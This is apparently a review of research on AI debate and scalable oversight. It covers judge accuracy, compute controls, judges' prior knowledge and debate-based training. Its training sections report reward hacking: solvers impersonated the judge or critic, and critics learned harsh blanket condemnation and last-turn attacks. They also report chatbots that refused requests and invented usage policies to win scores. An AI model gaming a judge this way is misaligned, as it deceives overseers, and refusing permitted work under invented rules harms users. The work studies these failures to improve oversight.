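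*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports mixed results for two recent judges reading debates with the same 100-word limit per turn. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Transcript length can't easily explain why they moved in opposite directions, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to their reasoning. A direct test would give one judge the same transcripts and vary only how long it may reason. Kenton and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but its judges are now old.

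### One critique is enough

The strongest evidence against a token-budget explanation comes from a shortened debate that Elasky and colleagues tested. The judge saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening. The table compares this version with full consultancy and full debate. Token counts include the judge's tokens but exclude the original answer, which all conditions share.

| Strong model / judge | Tokens per task: consultancy / opening only / full debate | Wrong verdicts: consultancy / opening only / full debate |
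|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 38,000 / 30,600 / 60,300 | 19.5% / 11.3% / 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 59,100 / 43,400 / 89,900 | 19.2% / 9.2% / 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 89,600 / 57,200 / 107,900 | 30.3% / 20.0% / 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 22,900 / 20,700 / 35,600 | 18.1% / 18.0% / 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 37,100 / 27,600 / 56,300 | 23.6% / 22.6% / 22.4% |

Full debate used 20% to 60% more tokens than consultancy, so its results alone can't rule out extra computation as the cause of the gain. The opening-only version used 10% to 36% fewer tokens than consultancy but still cut wrong verdicts by 8 to 10 percentage points in the three pairings where full debate helped. The token counts are rough, and those for gpt-oss omit any hidden reasoning that the provider didn't return, but the savings are large in most pairings.

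In the three successful pairings, the opening-only and full versions had statistically indistinguishable macro-F1 scores, and the judge gave the same verdict with both versions in 94% to 99% of cases, so the critic's opening accounts for the whole measurable gain.

In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic's opening improved the judge's score more than the proposer's defence did, and it used fewer tokens. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.661 when it saw only the answer. Letting the proposer defend the answer raised the score to 0.692 and used about 17,000 more tokens, while adding the critic's opening instead raised it to 0.846 and used about 9,500 more. The difference was smaller with the simpler judge prompt, where the proposer's defence added 0.028 and the critic added 0.101.

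Refutation may still be useful, because the critic writes its opening after reading the proposer's answer and can already refute it there. The exchange that followed added nothing. Longer exchanges might still be worth having in training, though *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) notes that debate training takes more resources than its baseline.

### Two consultants as a compute control

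Elasky and colleagues also tried to match computation by increasing the amount used in consultancy. Two copies of the strong model each wrote and defended an answer without seeing the other's work. Unlike the double consultancy of Arnesen and colleagues, this version didn't assign the copies opposite answers.

| Strong model / judge | One consultant | Two consultants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
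| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.695 | 0.717 | +0.021 (p = 0.24) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.694 | 0.638 | −0.056 (p = 0.003) |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that extra computation does not explain debate's gain on the programming task. In the larger pairing, two consultancies should use about 76,000 tokens, more than the 60,300 for a debate, but their macro-F1 was still well below debate's 0.833.

But the judge gave a separate verdict on each consultant's answer, so doubling the consultants also doubled the number of answers to check. In debate, all the additional tokens go towards checking one answer. The total computation is at least as large with two consultants, but the computation per verdict may be no larger than with one. A second solution can help if the judge notices that it disagrees with the first, but nobody in this setup is assigned to find the flaw in either.

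We can learn little about the source of debate's gain from the smaller pairing, because debate produced no gain there. That leaves one informative pairing, on one task, with the original judge prompt. Switching to the simpler prompt raised the single-consultant score about four times as much as adding a second consultant did. Elasky and colleagues call the test preliminary and leave a matching test on the logic puzzles to future work.

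A closer match would use the critic's tokens on the same answer in some other way. With the computation needed for one debate in the larger pairing, the judge could check the answer alone almost three times and take a majority vote. This is unlikely to close the gap, since the opening-only debate produced the same gain with less computation, but it would test the explanation more directly than a second consultant does.

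### Discussion among equals

Research on multi-agent debate has dealt with the same problem for longer, although it studies a different procedure. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes the usual form, in which several models, often copies of one another, first answer a question independently. They then read all the answers and revise their own over a few rounds before taking a majority vote. No model has to defend an assigned side, and no weaker judge decides the answer.

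The natural control is self-consistency, which takes a vote over independent answers with no discussion. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that the first round of a discussion is identical to self-consistency. Comparing a discussion with a single answer therefore counts any gain that voting alone would have achieved as a gain from discussion.

The gains often shrink or vanish against this control. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that discussion was no better than majority voting over the same number of responses. *Should we be going MAD?* (2023) found that discussion methods in their original form didn't outperform self-consistency and usually needed more model calls. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that discussion beat voting only slightly on average, because many wins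 and losses cancelled out.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why the gain would come from voting rather than discussion. It treats each round as a Bayesian update in which agents revise their beliefs after seeing the others' answers. In this model the agents' average accuracy is a martingale, so its expected value after the next round equals its current value. A single discussion can raise or lower accuracy, but discussion doesn't improve it on average. The model leaves out the possibility that an agent can recognize a correct argument.

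That possibility matters most on hard problems. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* describes a competition mathematics question on which four samples produced four different answers, one of them correct. A vote can't identify the correct answer in that case, but agents that check each other's work might. But more discussion doesn't reliably help. On StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that adding agents raised accuracy while adding rounds lowered it.

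Even with the same number of samples, the result can depend on details of the baseline. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared discussion with a vote over three samples on questions with free-form answers. On 23% to 58% of the questions, no two samples had exactly the same wording, so there was no majority. In one comparison using Llama 3.3, discussion led by 11.2 points if such questions counted as wrong for the vote, but trailed by 2 points if the vote fell back on the first sample. Results can also depend on the settings of the discussion method. *Should we be going MAD?* found that adjusting how strongly agents were told to agree moved one method from last place to first.

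These results don't show that debate before a weaker judge fails. Discussion among equals tests whether strong models can improve their own answers, and majority voting is a reasonable baseline for that. Scalable oversight is concerned with whether a weaker judge can tell when a strong model is wrong. If copies of the strong model share a mistake, or all have the same reason to mislead, voting among them will confirm the wrong answer. A critic that shares the proposer's blind spots can fail in the same way, but it at least gives the judge a specific claim to check.

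## What did the judge already know?

A judge who knows the answer will usually give it with or without a debate. Suppose a judge knows the answers to a share k of two-option questions and guesses on the rest. Debate raises its accuracy on the guessed questions from 50% to d, but also talks it out of a share ℓ of the answers it knew. Then

gain = (1 − k) × (d − 50%) − k × ℓ

If d is 75% and the judge never gives up a known answer, debate raises the accuracy of a judge who knows nothing from 50% to 75%, and that of a judge who knows 70% of the answers from 85% to 92.5%. The second judge looks much better supervised, although debate raised its accuracy less. If debate also makes that judge give up one in ten of its known answers, the gain shrinks from 7.5 points to half a point. Final accuracy alone therefore overstates how much debate helped a knowledgeable judge, and a small gain can hide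 that debate fixed many of the judge's few mistakes.

### Stories the judge should not know

Michael and colleagues' use of fiction seems to have kept judges' prior knowledge out of the experiment. Judges started with probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%, so they can't have known many of the answers beforehand.

It is harder to be sure that a model judge doesn't already know the story. The stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. This was not a problem in their experiment, because GPT-4 only debated and could read the story anyway. But they warned that later researchers might struggle to guarantee that a model judge was relying on the debate rather than its memory.

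An experiment with a different purpose suggests how much a judge could answer from memory. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 QuALITY texts. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 455 million tokens about how the people, places and ideas in each text relate to one another, and trained the smaller model on them. Its accuracy on four-option questions, answered without the texts, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, according to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). That was 80% of the improvement it would have got from having the texts available. A judge trained this way would know much of the "hidden" story before anyone quoted from it.

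Training on the original texts alone did little, however, so a story's presence in the training data doesn't mean the model can answer questions about it. Experimenters can check this by having the judge answer the questions on its own. Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge scored 48% this way, which gives no sign that it remembered the stories, but each newer judge needs its own test.

### Two ways to measure the starting point

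One control is to have judges answer unaided in a separate condition, as both Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues did. This works well for models because the same model can answer a question in one conversation and judge the debate in another, with no memory of its first answer. People would remember their first answer, so the unaided condition needs different people or different questions. Any difference between the two groups of people or sets of questions then becomes part of the estimated gain.

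The other control is to ask the same judge the question before and after the debate. This removes differences between judges and lets an experimenter separate mistakes that the debate corrected from right answers that it overturned. But a judge who has committed to an answer may defend it, and a second look at the question might improve the answer even without a debate.

### Ten unfamiliar technologies

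Carro, Mester and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose the second control. They wrote 100 questions about ten technologies and discoveries, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and 3D-printed organs. They wanted questions that had clear answers but that people would have only weak opinions about.

Each topic has a true and a false general claim, for instance that people have or have not built supersonic aircraft. Each general pair has ten narrower pairs under it. In one, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false claim is that the government funded exploratory research and then decided such flight wasn't viable. Someone who believes the false general claim will tend to pick the false narrower one too.

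Claude Opus 4.5 was the debater and consultant throughout. Nothing was hidden from the judge. In five experiments, 507 people each judged one debate or consultancy. They chose between the general claims and then between the narrower ones. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, participants in most conditions answered the narrower question again. About half started with the true general belief and half with the false one.

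| Human judges | Before | After | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 34 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Assigned consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 23 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the small decline with consultancy was not. Consultancy still raised people's average confidence more than debate did (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68).

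### Did debate beat consultancy?

A significant gain in one group and no significant gain in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for people, and the result depends on the measure used. Debate leads by 18.8 points on the change in accuracy but by only 8.9 points on final accuracy. Simple tests on the published counts, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, give p-values of about 0.03 for the change and 0.25 for final accuracy.

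The two leads differ because the groups started ten points apart. The debate group seems to have been unlucky, since the other four human groups all started between 50% and 52%. Most of the gap comes from judges with the false general belief, who started at 20% in the debate group and 37.5% in the consultancy group. These judges also made up more of the debate group (45 of 92) than of the consultancy group (32 of 80), which contributed a little. Weighting the two kinds of judge equally would lower the consultancy group's starting score by about 2 points.

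A group that starts low can gain more easily. If everyone had just guessed again, both groups would have ended near 50%, so the debate group would have risen almost 9 points and the other would have fallen slightly.

Guessing again can't explain the whole gain, though, because it would change right and wrong answers equally often. That is roughly what happened in consultancy, where people changed 44% of their right answers and 41% of their wrong ones. After a debate, they changed 11% of their right answers and 35% of their wrong ones. Applying each protocol's rates to the same starting accuracy puts debate 10 to 14 points ahead, depending on which group's starting accuracy is used. This is a fairer estimate than either raw lead, but it is based on small counts.

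Two of the other groups provide better evidence on debate itself. They also answered before and after reading a debate, and only then discussed it with other judges. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% in another of 105, but neither gain is statistically significant alone. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, as 58 wrong answers became right and 25 right answers became wrong. A gain this large is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

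So debate helped people on these questions, probably by about 10 points rather than 16. Its advantage over consultancy is less certain. Even with the debate groups pooled, the p-value for that comparison is about 0.1 on either measure, because only 80 people judged consultancies. Consultancy judges also earned less on average (£11.48 an hour) than the main debate group (£16.93), which may have affected how carefully people read.

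Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to a related question. After a debate on one narrower pair, 89 people answered a question about another pair from the same topic, and 58.4% got it right. The main group's figure was 57.6%, but neither result is clearly above 50%, so their similarity is weak evidence of transfer.

Combining people's verdicts didn't remove the influence of prior beliefs. When the researchers formed groups of three and took majority votes, accuracy after debate was 83% for groups in which most members had started with the true general belief, and 42% for the other groups.

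### Stronger opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had already grouped judges by prior belief, on a subject where people's opinions are much stronger. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges assessed 121 claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued both sides, citing web pages that the judges couldn't read, some of which contained misinformation. Each protocol produced 448 sessions.

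| Judges | Debate, before → after | Assigned consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Here the two protocols started within 2 points of each other, so the 10-point difference in final accuracy is easier to interpret. Debate improved accuracy by 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its lead over consultancy is much larger among mainstream judges (15 points), mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. Among sceptics the lead is 4.7 points, which is not significant, and more than half of it was there at the start.

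Sceptics also began almost as accurate as everyone else, whereas in Carro and colleagues' debate group, people with the false general belief started more than 40 points behind. Scepticism about vaccines is evidently a poor predictor of whether someone knows how long droplets stay in the air.

Yet in both experiments, debate's advantage was that judges kept more of their right answers. Mainstream judges kept about 87% of their right answers after a debate and 64% after a consultancy, but they corrected wrong answers at nearly the same rate (43% and 42%).

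Part of this comes from assigning the consultant to argue for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. Judges who already had the right answer kept it 90% of the time when the consultant supported it, but only 49% of the time when the consultant argued against it.

A before-score doesn't measure every difference between groups of judges. Rahman and colleagues ran the debates after the consultancies, with 51 of the original 68 judges, whom they picked for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. The similar before-scores suggest that these 51 knew no more about COVID-19 than the full group, but they may have been better at weighing arguments, and they had more practice.

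### Models that started near the top

Carro and colleagues had commercial models judge the same kind of debates without telling them what to believe. These judges were at least 85% accurate before the debates, so they had few mistakes to correct and many right answers that they could change to wrong ones. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Before → after debate | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
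|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 11 of 171 (6%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 2 of 168 (1%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 11 of 180 (6%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 0 of 184 (0%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |

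Only GPT-5.2's gain was significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse with consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%, and that drop was significant.

The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgments, with models, which don't. The last two columns don't support that contrast well. None of the five models gave up right answers more often than people did, and three of them corrected a larger share of their mistakes. Much of the difference between people and models comes from their starting accuracy. If people had started at 85% and kept and corrected answers at the rates in the table, debate would have lowered their accuracy to about 81%.

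This comparison is also limited because the few questions a strong model gets wrong may be unusual. No domain expert checked the statements, so some of the "mistakes" may be errors in the answer key. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse than people at correcting its errors, and its starting score doesn't explain the difference.

Three small open-weight models started lower, between 68% and 74%, and all lost accuracy. The order of the arguments explains most of the loss. Gemma 3 4B was right 68% of the time when the true side came first and 27% when it came second. Its average of 47.5% reflects a bias toward the first speaker more than the content of the debate.

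### Can a prompt stand in for a belief?

To get judge models that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues put either the true or the false general claim in the judge's instructions and told it to respond "authentically from this perspective". This lowered starting accuracy to about 50%, as intended. The models chose the narrower statement that matched their assigned belief 87% of the time, whereas people chose the one that matched their own belief 67% of the time.

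| Judge starting from the false general belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 20% |

A model that stays wrong here may be failing to respond to the arguments, or it may be following its instructions. For the final verdict, it was instructed to take its stated belief into account, ignore its general knowledge, and change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may find these demands contradictory. GPT-5.2 got 85% of the questions right when it wasn't told what to believe, so its 6% can hardly measure how well it evaluates arguments.

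The wording also differed between protocols, as only the debate prompt reminded the judge of its earlier answer. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 14% of its answers after debates and 25% after consultancies, and the reminder may partly explain the difference.

Other research suggests that prompted beliefs are shallow. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, either in a prompt or by fine-tuning it on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the falsehood as true. A second model then argued against the false fact for four turns. The prompted model often abandoned it, while the fine-tuned one usually kept believing it. Carro and colleagues' judges mostly kept their prompted false beliefs, but they had instructions to stay in character, so the two results don't conflict.

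Telling a model that it doesn't know something is no more reliable. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to play people who had never heard of certain obscure products and organisations. In one test, two models denied knowing the real items in all 96 questions each was asked. Yet in a separate rating test under the same instruction, five models rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than invented items with similar names, on a seven-point scale. Asking a judge whether it knows an answer is therefore a poor check on whether it is using that knowledge. The problem varies by model. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) reports that open-weight models playing a character used information the character couldn't have in most replies, while most proprietary models did not.

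Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges personas based on the demographics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After debates in which the debaters also knew the persona, these judges were 78.5% accurate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1% for people. If the personas had reproduced people's beliefs, we would expect the judges to agree with the human verdicts more often. Agreement rose from 52% to 65% in consultancy, but went from 68% to 66% in debate. The higher accuracy in debate therefore isn't evidence about how debate affects people who hold those beliefs.

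Fine-tuning a false belief into the judge, as Slocum and colleagues did, would make it more like a person who is honestly mistaken. But the method worked least well for falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge, and the claim that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft may be one of them.

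## Do the gains hold when models are trained with debate?

Debate was originally proposed as a training method, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. Most of the experiments described so far only prompted models to debate, so they show how a judge performs when the debaters have not been trained on its verdicts. Elasky and colleagues call their own prompted test a narrower prerequisite. It measures whether debate makes a weak judge's verdicts more accurate, but not what a model would learn from those verdicts.

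Training pushes a model towards whatever the judge rewards, including answers the judge rewards by mistake. A mistake that affects one answer in a hundred hardly matters when the model is only prompted, but a trained model can learn to trigger it on every question, which is called reward hacking.

Testing judges on fixed sets of answers can miss flaws that appear when models are trained against them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger model's scores, then used them to train chatbots. Imitation training greatly narrowed the gap in how well judges that reasoned before scoring and judges that didn't matched the larger model. Yet chatbots trained with the non-reasoning judges earned ever higher scores from those judges and lower ones from the larger model. Chatbots trained with the reasoning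 judges earned high scores from the larger model, but they did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and declaring the refusal appropriate. An 8-billion-parameter model using this trick won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Theory also gives a reason not to equate a judge's accuracy with the accuracy of the model it trains. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem and proves that a few errors by the judge can cause a large error in what the model learns. It also finds cases where adversarial debate isn't the best way to learn from a judge.

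Training introduces more confounds. A debate produces more text per question than a single answer and may need more training steps. If one model learns both roles, part of its training goes into criticizing instead of solving. Experimenters must choose which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to report, and they may restrict what the models can write. Each of these can change how fast a model learns to exploit the judge, even if the opponent's arguments make no difference.

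### Stronger debaters, same judge accuracy

Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports an early attempt to train models with debate, using versions of Claude 2 and QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. One model argued for both answers to each question, and training rewarded each argument according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer to the other. The debaters never saw each other's arguments, so the protocol was closer to double consultancy than to debate with replies.

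The debaters' Elo ratings rose with training, but judges were not clearly more accurate with higher-rated debaters. Accuracy did rise when Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions. The table shows results on 500 other questions.

| Judge's training steps | Accuracy with arguments | Accuracy of a judge trained without arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
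| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each row averages over the full range of debaters, so the 4.6-point rise comes from a better judge. In the last column, a control judge trained on the same questions without the arguments did not improve, so the judge trained with them had learned something about reading arguments and not just about guessing answers.

When Radhakrishnan was training only the debaters, they learned the stylistic trick of opening the case for a wrong answer by conceding that the right one looked correct "at first glance". The trick stopped being a problem once Radhakrishnan trained the judge too. Arnesen and colleagues cite this work as an attempt that failed to raise judge accuracy significantly, in contrast to the gain from their own debate training.

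### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

If the aim is to produce a better model, judge accuracy matters only as a means to that. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by a team at Google DeepMind, therefore measures how often the trained model solves problems correctly. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge provides the reward.

The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen during training. It voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right, and the solver's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour.

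In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In debate, a critic first wrote a short comment on the solution and received a reward of 1 − r, so its reward rose as the solver's fell. The same model learned both roles. As an upper reference, the team also trained a solver on the true answers, which were otherwise used only for measurement.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

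| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, a PGR of 45%. Training with the weak judge had already raised the baseline about 6 points from its start, so the critic added much less at the peak. The PGR is also uncertain because its upper reference comes from one run. The team estimates a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but concedes that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

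The larger difference came after the peak. In the baseline, the judge's scores kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge classified correctly, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepted, and FN is the number of right answers it rejected. An MCC of 1 means perfect judgment, and 0 means the judgments have no relationship with the truth. The MCC fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer in debate.

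The baseline solver had learned to write the judge's opinion into its own solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge or a critic. One solution miscounted the orders in which a secretary could type a pile of letters, and included the line "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic's name, and the judge accepted the answer even though the baseline had no critic. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

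With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held. Accuracy can stay flat while the solver and critic both improve, so the team also matched each one against earlier and later versions of the other. The solver seemed to stop improving at about the same point, and the critic at about 25%.

The team doesn't know why debate fell short of the upper reference. In a separate test, it trained only the critic, using true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may be too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy, for good criticism to be rewarded reliably.

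The choice of checkpoint matters because only the baseline declines with further training. Comparing peaks assumes that the baseline's training stops at its best checkpoint, but finding that checkpoint requires an answer key. Without one, a developer could easily train past the peak, and debate's practical advantage would then exceed 2 points.

### Critics learn to exploit the judge too

These results depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that, with current models and protocols, "hacking the judge is the default outcome" of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

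Even with the limit, the critic's behaviour changed. Its usual prompt told it to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training, but later it rarely conceded anything. A second prompt, which asked for the strongest case against the solution, led to the same behaviour. This is a serious problem for anyone extrapolating from Elasky and colleagues' prompted critic, which was free to agree with a correct answer. Training that rewards only disagreement may override an instruction to be fair.

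*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses, as a contrast, a concurrent experiment that found more severe hacking alongside a gain in accuracy. That experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In one version of debate, the solver proposed an answer and the critic replied. In a longer version, the solver then rebutted the critic, and the critic replied again. The baseline rewarded a solver for convincing the judge with no critic, and an upper reference used the true answers.

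Accuracy rose in all four conditions. With the Llama judge, both debate versions ended with accuracy between the baseline and the upper reference. With a second judge as capable as the solver, the conditions were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could already recognize nearly all correct answers.

But after about 50 training steps with the longer debate, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

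The solver probably improved even as the judge got worse because training compared eight attempts at each problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose harsh criticism lowers the judge's score for right answers from 0.8 to 0.4, and for wrong answers from 0.5 to 0.1. The judge now rejects both kinds, but right answers still score 0.3 higher, so the solver still learns to produce them. A judge that accepts persuasive wrong answers does more damage, because it can score a wrong answer above a right one.

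For this reason, some hacking by the critic may be tolerable. In its account of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team says it would keep only the solver's first answer at deployment and discard the rest of the debate. It compares the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of the truth. The comparison holds only if right answers still rank above wrong ones despite the critic's tricks, and the collapse without word limits shows that they may not. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) also found that players settled into uninformative or exploitative strategies, in a small experiment that trained a 1-billion-parameter model under a different debate protocol.

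### What else could explain the gains?

The two experiments share a basic design but differ in their controls.

| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Room to improve at the start | Considerable | Little, according to the DeepMind team |
| Limit on the critic | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens per passage |
| Last word before the verdict | Critic, except in versions with a rebuttal | Critic |
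| Training examples per step | Divided about equally between solver and critic | Solver and critic both learn from every debate |
| Repetition | Several runs of the baseline and debate | One random seed |
| Test with an untrained critic | Preliminary, no better than the baseline | None |
| Baseline with matched computation | None reported | None reported |

The Qwen result is the weaker evidence for debate. The experiment used a single seed, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline's. The four-turn debate could also use up to 4,608 tokens, including each side's private reasoning, while a single solution with its private reasoning could use only 1,536. The critic's large token allowance and final turn probably encouraged the hacking, but the two experiments also used different models and problems, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either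 the allowance or the final turn.

In the Gemini experiment, debate needed more steps than the baseline to reach its peak. Extra steps alone don't explain its lead, because the baseline got worse when training continued, but slower learning might. To keep the two players stable, the team cut debate's learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter of the baseline's. Only about half of each batch trained the solver. Both changes could delay the discovery of tricks that fool the judge, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports no baseline with either of them.

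As a rough illustration, if a quarter of the learning rate meant a quarter of the progress per step, the end of a debate run would correspond to a point 25% of the way through a baseline run of the same length, before the baseline solver's impersonations had reached 90%. The lower learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because debate's accuracy stopped rising and held steady, whereas a solver that was only learning more slowly should have kept changing. Debate's peak accuracy was also higher, although a lower learning rate can sometimes raise the peak by itself.

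The prompts may also have mattered. Both the baseline solver and the debate solver were warned that an opponent named Bob would scrutinize their work. This kept their instructions equal, but Bob was absent from the baseline, so the solver there could impersonate him.

The Gemini experiment also tested a weakened judge, with its reasoning turned off and its response limited to under 50 words. Adding a critic kept this judge accurate for longer, and letting the solver rebut the critic helped further. With the rebuttal, the solver was nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the stronger judge. This is stronger evidence that the exchange itself helps, but the solver's first answer also received only about a third of the training in the three-turn version, compared with half in the two-turn version, so slower learning could again account for part of the difference.

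It is also unclear whether the critic needs to learn. The DeepMind team says it does, because preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than the baseline. If that holds up, giving the judge a critique to read isn't enough. Giving the judge more text didn't automatically help either. When the team showed the judge two solutions side by side, with the total number of judgments matched to a baseline, the solver hacked that judge faster.

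Arcadia Alignment, a research group, came to a different view after approximating training with selection, which takes less compute. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 programming, formal-proof and puzzle problems, and 50 critiques of each solution. It then simulated a solver that submits whichever of ten solutions scores best with a weaker judge, and a critic that picks the most damaging of ten critiques. Adding a critic generally improved the chosen solutions. Choosing the critiques adversarially made no clear difference, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

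Arcadia Alignment also controlled for token budget, which neither training experiment did. It gave a lone solver extra thinking tokens to match the longest debate transcript. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the solver with extra tokens did better on formal proofs.

Training can uncover a trick that works on every problem, whereas selection only picks among answers the model would have written anyway. The DeepMind team found that learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. An untrained critic might therefore be good enough against ten samples but fail against a solver trained on thousands of problems. *RLAC* (2025) trained solvers and critics together and found learning critics more effective than fixed ones. However, its critic only proposed a possible flaw, such as a test a program might fail, and an external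 tool checked it, so the critic could win only by finding a real error. A critic facing a weak judge can also win by sounding convincing.

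## In weak-to-strong training, what did the strong model know beforehand?

Weak-to-strong training involves no exchange between judge and helper. If a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model, the extra accuracy can't have come from the labels alone.

Burns and colleagues expected the strong model's knowledge to come from pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text before anyone fine-tunes it for a task. They reasoned that a strong model already understands many tasks, so the weak supervisor only has to bring out that knowledge. The method therefore relies on prior knowledge, but this can make results misleading in two ways. The strong model might have done just as well without the weak labels, or it might have seen people do the task in its pretraining data, which won't happen with tasks that no person can do.

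### Three training runs

Each result requires three fine-tuning runs. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the true labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those weak labels. They then fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels to get a ceiling, which is meant to represent everything the large model can do on the task. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the fraction of the gap between the weak model's score and this ceiling that the student closes.

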